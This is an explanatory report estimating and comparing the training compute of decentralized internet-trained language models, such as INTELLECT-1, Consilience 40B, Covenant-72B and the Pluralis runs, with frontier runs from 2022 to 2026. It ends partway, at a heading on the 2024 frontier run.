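# Training compute of decentralized AI runs compared with frontier runs, 2022 to 2026

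## What counts as a decentralized run, and how is training compute measured?

Decentralized training builds an AI model on computers in many places, usually with different owners, that exchange their results over the ordinary internet. Most large language models are instead trained by a single company in one data center or a few linked ones, where special high-speed cables let thousands of identical chips work as one machine for weeks or months. A handful of start-ups and volunteer groups have tried to do without the data center. One of them, Prime Intellect, finished a well-known attempt, INTELLECT-1, in November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong et al., 2024) presents the model as the first of its size that contributors across the globe trained together. The report also gives unusually complete numbers, so this section uses INTELLECT-1 as its worked example.

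The gap between decentralized and frontier runs also matters to regulators. A data center with tens of thousands of chips uses a lot of power, and few companies can afford one, so an inspector can find it and estimate what it can do. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call such sites an attractive lever for governance for these reasons, but warn that newer training methods weaken it. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 contacted one another about every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to hide could lengthen the interval. As *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, points out, many proposals for monitoring AI therefore depend on internet training staying far behind. If it does, the models regulators might miss will be small.

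### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is, in effect, a very large formula that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters. A token is about three quarters of an English word, though the exact figure depends on how the developer splits the text. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

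One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP a run performs. FLOP/s, which is often confused with FLOP, is the number of operations a chip or network performs per second. Nvidia's H100, the chip in INTELLECT-1's machines, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

Two counting conventions affect comparisons of training compute. The first is whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. Some authors count it as one, while Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts it as two, in line with chip makers' data sheets. Mixing these conventions makes comparisons wrong by a factor of two. The second is how to treat numerical precision, since chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. The European Commission (2025), in an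 annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI, counts every operation equally whatever the precision, as Epoch AI does.

Training usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random parameters and learns from a huge body of general text. In post-training, the developers refine that model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. INTELLECT-1's pretraining used 1 trillion tokens, while the largest of its 16 fine-tuning runs used 3.3 billion, about a third of one percent as many. Reinforcement learning can use much more compute than that fine-tuning did. Training compute excludes the failed experiments that taught the developers how to set up the final run, which probably makes every developer look more efficient than it was.

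### Counting the operations

The standard estimate needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition: the model multiplies an incoming number by the parameter and adds the product to a running sum. This forward pass therefore costs about 2N operations per token. The computer then compares the prediction with the true next token and works backward through the layers to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass needs two results at every layer. One is how the error depends on the parameters themselves, which is what the update requires; the other is how it depends on the numbers that came into the layer, without which the calculation could not continue to the layer before. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4N.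 The update itself hardly matters, because it happens only once for a large batch of tokens. Multiplying by the number of tokens gives

C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. For INTELLECT-1:

6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10^22 FLOP

or 6e22 in the usual shorthand, a 6 with 22 zeros behind it. Epoch AI arrives at the same number.

The rule is approximate. It leaves out part of the attention mechanism, in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, puts this part at 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the length of the text the model handles at once, d is the width of its layers and L is their number. With INTELLECT-1's values (8,192, 4,096 and 42), this adds 8.5 billion operations, or about 14 percent, to the 60 billion from 6N. The rule also overcounts by some 5 percent if INTELLECT-1's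 10 billion parameters include the table that turns tokens into numbers, because the model looks up that table's roughly half a billion parameters without multiplying anything. Neither correction matters much when the runs being compared differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative blocks, the "experts", and the model sends each token through only a few of them. N in the formula must therefore be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for any one token, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database of models, follows this practice. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active, would need the same training compute per token as an ordinary ("dense") model with 25 billion, so using the total would overstate its compute twentyfold.

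### Counting the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed used to train the model. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs, and Jaghouar and colleagues report 36 to 41 percent for INTELLECT-1.

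In principle the two methods should agree, but applying them carelessly to INTELLECT-1 gives very different results. The run used up to 112 H100 chips and lasted 42 days. Multiplying those figures by the chip's peak speed and the lowest reported utilization, 36.2 percent, gives about 1.5e23 FLOP, almost two and a half times the figure from 6ND. The gap is mostly because the run didn't use all 112 chips throughout. It began with 4 machines of 8 chips each and only gradually reached 14 machines.

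The 42-day figure is also misleading. The published step counts imply about 93,000 training steps, which at 38 minutes per hundred steps would take roughly 25 days of computing. The rest of the time was spent synchronizing, waiting while new machines downloaded the model, and presumably on stoppages. Over 25 days, at the 43 percent utilization that the team measured between synchronizations, 6e22 FLOP requires an average of about 65 chips, or eight machines, which is plausible for a run that grew from four machines to fourteen. The correct method, given in the European Commission's annex, is to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add the results.

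Other differences between the hardware and token-based figures remain even with careful accounting. Developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) explains that this adds another forward pass, so a raw count of chip operations would be about 8ND. Lost work also raises the hardware figure. When 4 of 12 machines dropped out of INTELLECT-1 at once, the team went back to a saved copy, and the chips repeated steps that appear only once in the token count.

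Epoch AI prefers to count operations when a developer has published parameter and token counts, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. The hardware method is most useful when a company keeps its model secret but outsiders know something about its chips. When neither kind of information is available, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from a model's test scores, which is much less reliable. At 90 percent confidence, an estimate it labels "confident" is accurate to within a factor of 3 either way, a "likely" one to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one to within a factor of 31. Decentralized projects tend to publish the parameter and token counts that 6ND requires, but frontier companies often do not, so most of the uncertainty in any comparison comes from the frontier estimates.

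### Why distance is a problem

In the usual method, data parallelism, every group of chips holds its own copy of the model and works on its own share of the text. After each step, all groups exchange their gradients, which are lists of proposed changes to every parameter, so that the copies stay identical. Each list is about as long as the model. Data-center cables carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes per second, and a step takes less than a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agora* that a single exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, Epoch AI calculated that each exchange would take 8 days at a typical home upload speed, and the whole run 5,000 years. Low-communication training makes the exchanges rarer and smaller. In DiLoCo, the best-known such method, each site trains its copy alone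 for many steps; the sites then average their accumulated changes, apply the average to a shared model and start again from there. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) found in *DiLoCo* that eight groups of chips did as well this way as with constant synchronization while communicating 500 times less. INTELLECT-1 synchronized every 100 steps and shortened each transmitted number from 32 bits to 8, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400. The method loses some efficiency, and the loss grows with the number of sites.

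### Which runs belong in the comparison

Researchers define "decentralized" differently. Kryś and colleagues use "decentralised" only for training on community-provided machines without a central coordinator, and "distributed" for a run that one company spreads over several of its own data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls both kinds decentralized, labeling the first "community-driven" and the second "organizational", and cites Meta's Llama 3 as organizational. Under that broader definition, a comparison with frontier companies would be nearly meaningless, because the same run could count as both decentralized and frontier.

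A run enters the main series here if it meets four conditions:

- It pretrains a model from scratch.
- Its machines sit at several separate sites.
- The sites exchange updates over ordinary internet links.
- Its developers have published enough, at a minimum the parameters and tokens, for outsiders to calculate the compute.

The first condition matters most. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), for example, describes reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model across a global network, but somebody else had already pretrained that model. Epoch AI's database includes the base model's compute in the total for models trained from it. That is sensible for measuring all the compute that went into a model, but here it would credit the network with computation done in a data center.

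The third condition excludes companies that connect their own data centers with dedicated fiber. The rule does not require home computers. INTELLECT-1's contributors supplied servers in up to eight data centers, but the links between them, at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, were still about a thousand times slower than those inside a modern cluster. *Covenant-72B* (2026) separates "permissionless" runs, which anyone may join, from those that admit only approved participants, such as INTELLECT-1. The rule includes both kinds. A stricter definition that allowed no coordinator would exclude every run, at least as of 2025, when Kryś and colleagues knew of no training protocol that had become fully decentralized.

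For 2022, the series makes an exception and uses a fine-tuning run, counting only the fine-tuning operations. Groups had already pretrained small models together by then (Dong and colleagues list DeDLOC, a 2021 project that trained a 170-million-parameter model on 91 assorted devices), but the only sizable candidates for 2022 are fine-tuning runs. The 2022 figure is therefore less reliable than the rest, and so is any trend that depends on it.

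### The gap ratio and the time lag

The frontier run is the training run with the most estimated compute among all models released up to a given date. The gap ratio is the frontier run's FLOP divided by the FLOP of the largest decentralized run of the same period. If the frontier run took 6e25 FLOP and the decentralized run took 6e22, the ratio is 1,000. The ratio compares only raw operations, so accounting for model quality requires a second measure, effective compute, which is the centralized compute that would have produced an equally good model.

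The time lag is the number of years between the date when a frontier language model first reached some level of compute and the date when a decentralized run reached the same level. It depends on both the ratio of frontier to decentralized compute and how fast frontier compute has been growing. At fivefold growth a year, Epoch AI's figure for recent frontier training, a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a lag of about 4.3 years. At threefold growth, the same ratio would correspond to about 6.3 years. A slowdown at the frontier could therefore lengthen the lag even if the ratio stayed the same.

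## Which decentralized runs were the largest, year by year?

The gap ratio's denominator is the compute of the largest decentralized run each year. The largest in 2024 was INTELLECT-1, at 6e22 FLOP. The largest in 2025 was Consilience 40B, at about 2.9e23 FLOP, and the largest so far in 2026 is Covenant-72B, at about 4.8e23 FLOP. The best candidate for 2022 only fine-tuned an existing model, using a little over 1e20 FLOP, and there are almost no candidates for 2023.

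Developers' claims are unreliable for this ranking because "largest" may refer to parameters, tokens or both, and some announcements describe plans that the developer never carried out. The calculations therefore use 6ND, where D is the number of tokens the network actually processed. Each run counts toward the year it ended, to match the use of release dates for frontier models.

### 2022 and 2023

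In November 2022 Together, a start-up that sells computing power for AI, released GPT-JT. Together had taken GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on about 3.5 billion tokens, using machines joined by links of about 1 gigabit per second. The fine-tuning therefore took

6 × 6 billion × 3.5 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP

The volunteer research group EleutherAI had already pretrained GPT-JT's base model, GPT-J, on about 400 billion tokens in a data center. By the same formula, that took 1.4e22 FLOP, more than a hundred times what Together's network added. Epoch AI's database includes the base model's compute in a fine-tuned model's total. Counting GPT-JT this way would make it seem that decentralized training had already reached 1e22 FLOP in 2022 and then hardly grew for two years. Even the smaller figure slightly overstates the progress of decentralized training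 in 2022, because fine-tuning a finished model for a short time is easier than keeping a pretraining run stable for weeks.

The series has no entry for 2023 because no run from that year is well documented. Research that year focused mostly on methods. Epoch AI examined more than 100 papers for its review of the field, which cites three from 2023 that later projects drew on: DiLoCo, SWARM, and CocktailSGD. SWARM splits a model's layers among unreliable machines. CocktailSGD combines several ways of compressing updates, and its developers tested it by fine-tuning models with up to 20 billion parameters.

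If the 2022 exception for fine-tuning also applied to 2023, CocktailSGD would be the natural candidate for the largest run. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on only about 1.1 billion tokens matches GPT-JT's compute, so a fine-tuning experiment of that kind could easily have equaled or somewhat exceeded it. Matching INTELLECT-1 would have taken 500 billion tokens, far more than such an experiment uses. The true value for 2023 is probably within about a factor of ten of GPT-JT's, but that is a guess, so 2023 is blank in the table. Calculations that need a 2023 figure can use GPT-JT's compute as the largest to date.

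### 2024

INTELLECT-1, which finished in November 2024, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, using 6e22 FLOP by the calculation in the previous section. The two corrections described there partly cancel, and together would raise the figure by 9 percent, to roughly 6.6e22. Most other runs on the list lack the detail needed for both corrections, so the table lists the uncorrected figure for every run.

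The other large project of the year came from Nous Research, a start-up that develops open models. In December 2024 it pretrained a model with 15 billion parameters over the internet to demonstrate DisTrO, its family of methods for reducing communication between machines. Most training software smooths updates with a running average of past gradients, called momentum. Under DisTrO, each machine keeps its own average, converts it into a set of frequencies and sends the others only the strongest components. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* compares this to JPEG compression, which converts an image's pixels into frequencies. For its next network, Nous sent only the sign (plus or minus) and position of each selected component, which cut the messages to less than a third of their previous size.

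The 15B Nous model had 50% more parameters than INTELLECT-1, so it would have taken the 2024 record if it had trained on more than about 670 billion tokens, at 9e21 FLOP per 100 billion. It probably didn't, because the run was meant to demonstrate a communication method, which doesn't require that much training. Epoch AI's end-of-2025 list of the largest decentralized pretraining runs includes INTELLECT-1 but not the Nous model from the same winter, which is indirect evidence that the Nous run used less compute. Without a firm token count, the table can give only an upper bound on its compute.

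### 2025

Nous followed its demonstration with a far more ambitious run on Psyche, a network that uses the Solana blockchain to coordinate the participating machines. The first model was to be Consilience, a dense model with 40 billion parameters, and the plan was to train it on 20 trillion tokens of web text and code. Completing that plan would have taken

6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

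which is ten times the compute of any decentralized run in the table. Nous announced Consilience as the largest pretraining run conducted over the internet on the strength of those numbers.

The run ended long before that. In Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company declared that the test had proved its point and turned the network over to several other models. It again called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever, both by parameters and by the size of the dataset, but it published no final token count with the announcement. The count comes from a competitor. Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, compares its own model with Consilience in *Covenant-72B* and lists 1.2 trillion tokens for the checkpoint it tested, about 6 percent of the plan. That gives

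6 × 40 billion × 1.2 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP

or nearly five times INTELLECT-1.

The second-hand token count seems plausible. Covenant AI had no reason to exaggerate a rival's training, and the count is the right order of magnitude for a run that Nous described as having the largest dataset to date. But Covenant AI still called Consilience an ongoing run in 2026, although Nous had moved on by then. If Nous did train the model further after that checkpoint, 2.9e23 is too low by 2.4e22 for every additional 100 billion tokens.

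The model's test scores also look wrong for its size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, Covenant AI measured 24.2 percent for Consilience, no better than guessing, and 32.7 percent for INTELLECT-1. Consilience also did worse on most of the other tests in the comparison. These scores could result from how Consilience was trained rather than from an inflated token count. Developers usually finish pretraining by lowering the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and often switch to higher-quality text at the same time. This tends to raise test scores considerably. Nous intended to train Consilience without a final phase of better data and to release a polished version separately. The run also stopped at 6 percent of its schedule, so its learning rate had presumably not dropped much. The scores are a good reason not to treat Consilience as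 five times better than INTELLECT-1, but they are weak evidence of how many operations its chips performed.

Nous abandoned this run, but it still meets the four conditions, since Nous pretrained the model from scratch over the internet and released a checkpoint that others could test. The operations took place whether or not Nous was satisfied with the result. One could reasonably count only completed runs, in which case INTELLECT-1 would remain the record holder through the end of 2025 and the 2025 denominator would fall by a factor of almost five.

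In DiLoCo and DisTrO, every participant must be able to hold the whole model, which for tens of billions of parameters means a server with several expensive chips. That year Pluralis Research, an Australian-founded company, wanted to use home graphics cards, so it cut the model into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and gave each card only one. The first card processes a piece of text and sends its intermediate results to a card holding the second stage, and so on to the last stage. The corrections then travel back along the same path.

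This solves the memory problem but creates heavy traffic, because results must cross the internet at every boundary between stages. In the 8-billion-class model that Pluralis trained later, each batch of text produces a table of 4,096 by 5,120 numbers at every boundary. That is 671 megabits, which takes more than three seconds to send over a home connection of 200 megabits per second. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to shrink this traffic about a hundredfold. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that passes from layer to layer. If every layer's additions are restricted to the same small set of directions, the sender can transmit just how far the total extends along each direction, and the receiver can rebuild the full table exactly. In the paper's main experiments, the sender transmitted 40 numbers per token instead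 of 4,096.

Pluralis used the method in Node0-7.5B, which volunteers could join, in September 2025. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* gives its total as 36.6 billion tokens:

6 × 7.5 billion × 36.6 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP

Node0 used less than 1 percent of Consilience's training compute and under 3 percent of INTELLECT-1's. It had almost as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, so nearly all the difference between these two comes from the amount of text used in training.

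0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says it trained an even bigger model, DiLoCoX-107B, with China Mobile in July 2025. It bases its claim to the record on the number of parameters alone, which isn't enough to rank the run by compute.

### Why Epoch AI's range is wider

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized pretraining runs used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP, and it named three: INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B and an 8-billion-parameter "Protocol Model" from Pluralis. INTELLECT-1's compute matches the bottom of that range, but the other two runs fit the range less well.

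Consilience, at 2.9e23 FLOP, is at only about half the upper end of Epoch AI's range. To use 6e23 FLOP, the model would have had to process 2.5 trillion tokens, about twice the count in Covenant AI's comparison. Epoch AI shows its calculation only for INTELLECT-1, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The simplest explanation is that Epoch AI rounded the range. The upper end is exactly ten times the lower end, and the article uses the range to make an order-of-magnitude comparison, that decentralized runs were about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI may also have had a later or higher token count for Consilience. Either way, the estimates differ by a factor of two, which is less than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows even for estimates it labels "confident".

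The Protocol Model is a bigger puzzle, because it almost certainly doesn't belong in the range at all. The name refers to the 8-billion-parameter model with which Ramasinghe and colleagues tested their compression method across four regions in North America, Europe and Asia. At that size, 6e22 FLOP would require 1.25 trillion tokens. The test ran on 64 Nvidia L4 chips, a modest model with a peak speed of about 1.2e14 FLOP/s in the usual 16-bit format. Working without interruption at their full theoretical speed, these chips would have needed

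6 × 10^22 ÷ (64 × 1.2 × 10^14) ≈ 7.8 million seconds

or 90 days. At a more realistic utilization of 40 percent, it would have been more than seven months. Ramasinghe and colleagues dismissed another of their tests as infeasible because it would have taken over 200 days, so they are unlikely to have run this one for longer. Their purpose was to compare how quickly the model learned with and without fast cables, and for that a short run is enough. Even a full month at 40 percent utilization would have produced only 8e21 FLOP. Epoch AI may have included the model because of its parameter count, which is similar to INTELLECT-1's.

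Consilience holds the 2025 record under either estimate, but the top of Epoch AI's range shouldn't be used as the size of a particular run. Using 6e23 instead of 2.9e23 would roughly halve the 2025 gap ratio and make Covenant-72B, finished in 2026, appear smaller than the 2025 record.

### 2026

Covenant-72B was already in training when Epoch AI published its range. Covenant AI released the results in March 2026 and called the run the largest of its kind in both compute and model size. The model has 72 billion parameters and saw about 1.1 trillion tokens. Of these, 1.09 trillion were ordinary web text, and the last 14.2 billion were a more select mixture of instructions, code, mathematics and other material. The compute is

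6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The corrections are smaller here than for INTELLECT-1. Covenant AI trained on passages of only 2,048 tokens, so attention adds about 8 billion operations per token to the basic 432 billion, less than 2 percent. The table that turns tokens into numbers needs no deduction, because the model multiplies by the same table at the end to predict the next word. The total leaves out a later fine-tuning stage on 14.8 billion tokens, which Covenant AI ran separately from the network and which would add only about 1 percent.

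Other details in the same report make it possible to check the token count. Participants worked in rounds. In every round each of them took 30 training steps on its own, with 192 passages per step, and then shared a compressed update. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round, which comes to

16.9 × 30 × 192 × 2,048 ≈ 200 million tokens per round

At that rate, 1.09 trillion tokens take about 5,500 rounds. A round lasted a little over 21 minutes, so the whole run would have taken about 80 days, which is consistent with a project that was under way in December and finished by March. The model's scores also support the claimed token count. In Covenant AI's tests, it scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, slightly ahead of Llama 2 70B, a model of nearly the same size that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens in a data center. A model of this size could hardly score that high after training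 on only a small fraction of the claimed data. Covenant AI chose the tests, but it has published the model, so anyone with the hardware can repeat them.

Training compute is harder to measure on networks that anyone can join, because some participants' updates are rejected. Covenant-72B was trained on Bittensor, a blockchain project that rewards people for contributing to AI tasks, and some participants may try to collect the reward without doing the work. A validator therefore checked whether each update improved the model on a small sample of text, and accepted at most 20 updates per round. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and the validator accepted 16.9. The published token count probably covers only the accepted updates, since Covenant AI had to extend its schedule when participation was too low to reach the planned number of tokens. If everyone who submitted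 an update did a full share of the computing, the network's chips performed as much as 6.9e23 FLOP, 44 percent more than went into the model.

The lower figure is better for the gap ratio because rejected updates never entered the model, and some may have been copies of other people's work. The steps INTELLECT-1 repeated after a crash are a similar case. But the difference between the two figures shows that an open network uses part of its capacity on redundant work, and that a hardware-based estimate of such a run could be well above one based on tokens.

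The 2026 run was called open, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. At least 70 different participants took part over the whole run. Like the record runs of 2024 and 2025, it used a method in which every contributor holds a complete copy of the model. Covenant AI mainly improved the compression. From every block of 4,096 parameter changes, a participant sent only the 64 largest, each rounded to 2 bits. Even with the information about where those 64 values belong, the messages were 146 times smaller than uncompressed ones. Participants stored the changes they left out locally and added them to their next update.

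### The later Pluralis runs

In May 2026, Pluralis followed Node0 with Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters. The company had learned from Node0 that message size was no longer the main obstacle. Cards holding the same stage still had to synchronize every update before any could continue, so each step waited for the slowest connection. In the new run, each card updated its own copy independently. Cards with the same stage occasionally averaged a small random selection of their parameters in the background (5 percent in Avraham and colleagues' example). A slightly outdated average does little harm because parameters change slowly from one step to the next, whereas gradients vary too much for this to work.

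There are two token counts for this run. Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion, while Pluralis' documentation has 531.8 billion. The first looks like a rounded version of the second, and the table uses the more precise one:

6 × 8.6 billion × 531.8 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

With 500 billion tokens, the training compute would be 2.6e22 operations. At the reported speed of about 170,000 tokens per second, the full 40-day run would have produced 590 billion tokens, so either token count is possible if the network was slower or idle for part of the time. The chips performed about a third more operations than this compute estimate because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory.

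Pluralis-8B used nearly 17 times as much compute as Node0 had eight months earlier. That was still less than half as much as INTELLECT-1 had used a year and a half before, and about 6 percent as much as Covenant-72B. Cutting a model into stages lets people with ordinary graphics cards take part, but so far no run that does this has set a compute record for decentralized training.

It is also unclear how much of the computing those people did. Avraham and colleagues describe a run by 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer cards, together with a small set of machines operated by the company. On the public dashboard, Pluralis at one point attributed 92 percent of the network's theoretical speed to its own machines and 8 percent to contributors, whose share was about 2,300 trillion FLOP/s, roughly what two or three H100 chips provide. The node count had peaked at 61 by then, so the snapshot probably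 dates from early in the run, before most of the 330 had joined, and the contributors' share may have risen later. If it stayed at 8 percent, they supplied only about 2e21 FLOP in total. The run still qualifies, since the conditions permit one owner to supply most of the hardware, but its total of 2.7e22 FLOP overstates what volunteers alone contributed.

In September 2026 the company tested a new version of its software with Pluralis-13B. The model was bigger, but the run was short, at 62.4 billion tokens:

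6 × 13 billion × 62.4 billion ≈ 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is less than a fifth of the compute of Pluralis-8B. The test was meant to see whether the cards could send intermediate results directly to one another, instead of through central coordinating machines as in the earlier runs.

### Is there anything larger in 2026?

Another candidate is Paralex, an 8-billion-parameter model. Chutes, a team on the Bittensor network, announced at a Bittensor conference at the end of September that it had trained the model on Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards. A press release, BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), gives the reported cost as $6,500 but doesn't give the number of tokens.

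The run's $6,500 cost is too low for it to have set a record. An RTX 5090 can perform about 2.1e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so matching Covenant-72B would take more than 600,000 GPU-hours even at full speed. The budget would then pay about one cent per hour, and nobody rents out such a card for so little. At a more plausible 40 cents per hour and 40 percent utilization, $6,500 buys around 5e21 FLOP, enough to train a model of this size on roughly 100 billion tokens. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because it depends on an assumed price and on what Chutes included in its costs, but it would have to be almost a hundred times too low to change the ranking.

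Covenant-72B is therefore well ahead of the later runs whose training compute can be estimated. Its rank for 2026 is provisional, because nearly three months remain and a project that has published little so far may turn out to be larger. For instance, 0G Labs said in March that it had begun to retrain its 107-billion-parameter model in public, and that run would pass Covenant-72B in training compute after about 740 billion tokens.

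Compute estimates for the record holders are less uncertain than is usual for frontier models. The developers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B have published parameter and token counts, and corrections change those estimates by less than 10 percent. The estimate for Consilience relies on a competitor's token count and could be off by a factor of two if the higher end of Epoch AI's range is based on better information. GPT-JT's compute is easy to calculate, but it was used for a different kind of training.

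In the table, R marks a figure that a developer or another named organization reported, C marks a figure calculated from reported figures using 6ND, and E marks an estimate that needed further assumptions. Each year's largest run comes first.

| Year | Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who reports the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-JT, fine-tuning only (November) | 6 billion (R) | about 3.5 billion (R) | 1.3e20 (C) | Together |
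| 2023 | No well-documented run | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | INTELLECT-1 (November) | 10 billion (R) | 1 trillion (R) | 6.0e22 (C) | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| 2024 | Nous 15B demonstration (December) | 15 billion (R) | not established | below 6e22 (E) | Nous Research |
| 2025 | Consilience 40B, stopped early | 40 billion (R) | 1.2 trillion (R) | 2.9e23 (C) | Nous Research for parameters, *Covenant-72B* for tokens |
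| 2025 | Protocol Model 8B, a test | 8 billion (R) | not established | below 1e22 (E) | Ramasinghe and colleagues |
| 2025 | Node0-7.5B (September) | 7.5 billion (R) | 36.6 billion (R) | 1.6e21 (C) | Pluralis |
| 2026 | Covenant-72B (March) | 72 billion (R) | 1.1 trillion (R) | 4.8e23 (C) | *Covenant-72B* |
| 2026 | Pluralis-8B (May) | 8.6 billion (R) | 531.8 billion (R) | 2.7e22 (C) | Avraham and colleagues for parameters, Pluralis for tokens |
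| 2026 | Paralex 8B (announced September) | 8 billion (R) | about 100 billion (E) | about 5e21 (E) | BrandingBuzz.Agency for parameters and cost |
| 2026 | Pluralis-13B (September) | 13 billion (R) | 62.4 billion (R) | 4.9e21 (C) | Pluralis |

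## How much compute did frontier runs use in the same years?

The largest frontier run of 2022 was Google's PaLM, at about 2.5e24 FLOP. By the end of 2025, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, or 200 times as much. Developers published the numbers behind only two of the figures in between. Outsiders estimated the others from leaked hardware details, public remarks and test scores. There is no firm figure for 2026.

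Companies release models some time after training them, so a series dated by release lags somewhat behind the true frontier. The series also omits unannounced models. Epoch AI acknowledges both problems with its data in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), but thinks the largest models of any period are likely to become publicly known.

### Two runs with published numbers

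Google described PaLM in April 2022 as a dense model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens:

6 × 540 billion × 780 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This figure is about as reliable as those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B. PaLM's rank is a little less certain, because OpenAI never published how much compute it used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

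The other disclosed run is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 3.8e25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the same figure in its mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 1e25 FLOP, which marks each entry "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". Very few developers at this scale report their compute outright, but the start-up Inflection announced 1e25 FLOP for Inflection-2.

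### How to estimate GPT-4's compute from its chips

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on, so 6ND can't be used to estimate its compute. Epoch AI used the hardware method instead and estimated 2.1e25 FLOP. The main inputs became public through a leak, and the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, uses the same duration for the run. An A100, the predecessor of the H100, has a peak speed of about 3.12e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the whole cluster could perform at most

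25,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 = 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Ninety-five days are about 8.2 million seconds. At full speed, the chips would have performed 6.4e25 operations in that time. A utilization of 33 percent brings the total to

6.4 × 10^25 × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Utilization is the least certain input. With utilization of 30 to 50 percent, the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, and 90 to 100 days of training, the estimate falls between 1.8e25 and 3.4e25. Epoch AI's figure is near the bottom of that range. The estimate is also proportional to the leaked chip count, which OpenAI has never confirmed. Still, the estimate is unlikely to be off by a factor of ten, because that would require a cluster of 250,000 A100s or only 2,500.

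### Gemini 1.0 Ultra and estimates from test scores

For some models, outsiders don't know the chips either, so Epoch AI infers compute from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that matches the model's score on each test and uses the median of these estimates.

Epoch AI tested this method by removing models of known compute one at a time and estimating each from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 percent interval for the error ran from 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6e25 instead of 3.8e25. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, it gave 4.6e24 instead of 1.0e24. Overestimates like this are a particular risk with newer models, because training methods improve and a recent model can reach a high score with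 less compute than the curve implies. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for "reasoning" models, which do a lot of extra computing when they answer a question.

Epoch AI estimates that Google used 5.0e25 FLOP to train Gemini 1.0 Ultra, based on test scores and what it knew about the hardware. It labels this estimate "low-precision". Epoch AI doesn't attach a fixed error to that label, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has the same label, it gives a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, about a factor of three either way. A similar margin seems fair for Gemini.

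Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and opened it to the public in February 2024. The series includes it under 2023 because it was the largest model announced that year. If models were dated by public release instead, the 2023 frontier run would be GPT-4, which used less than half as much compute.

### Which run was the frontier in 2024?

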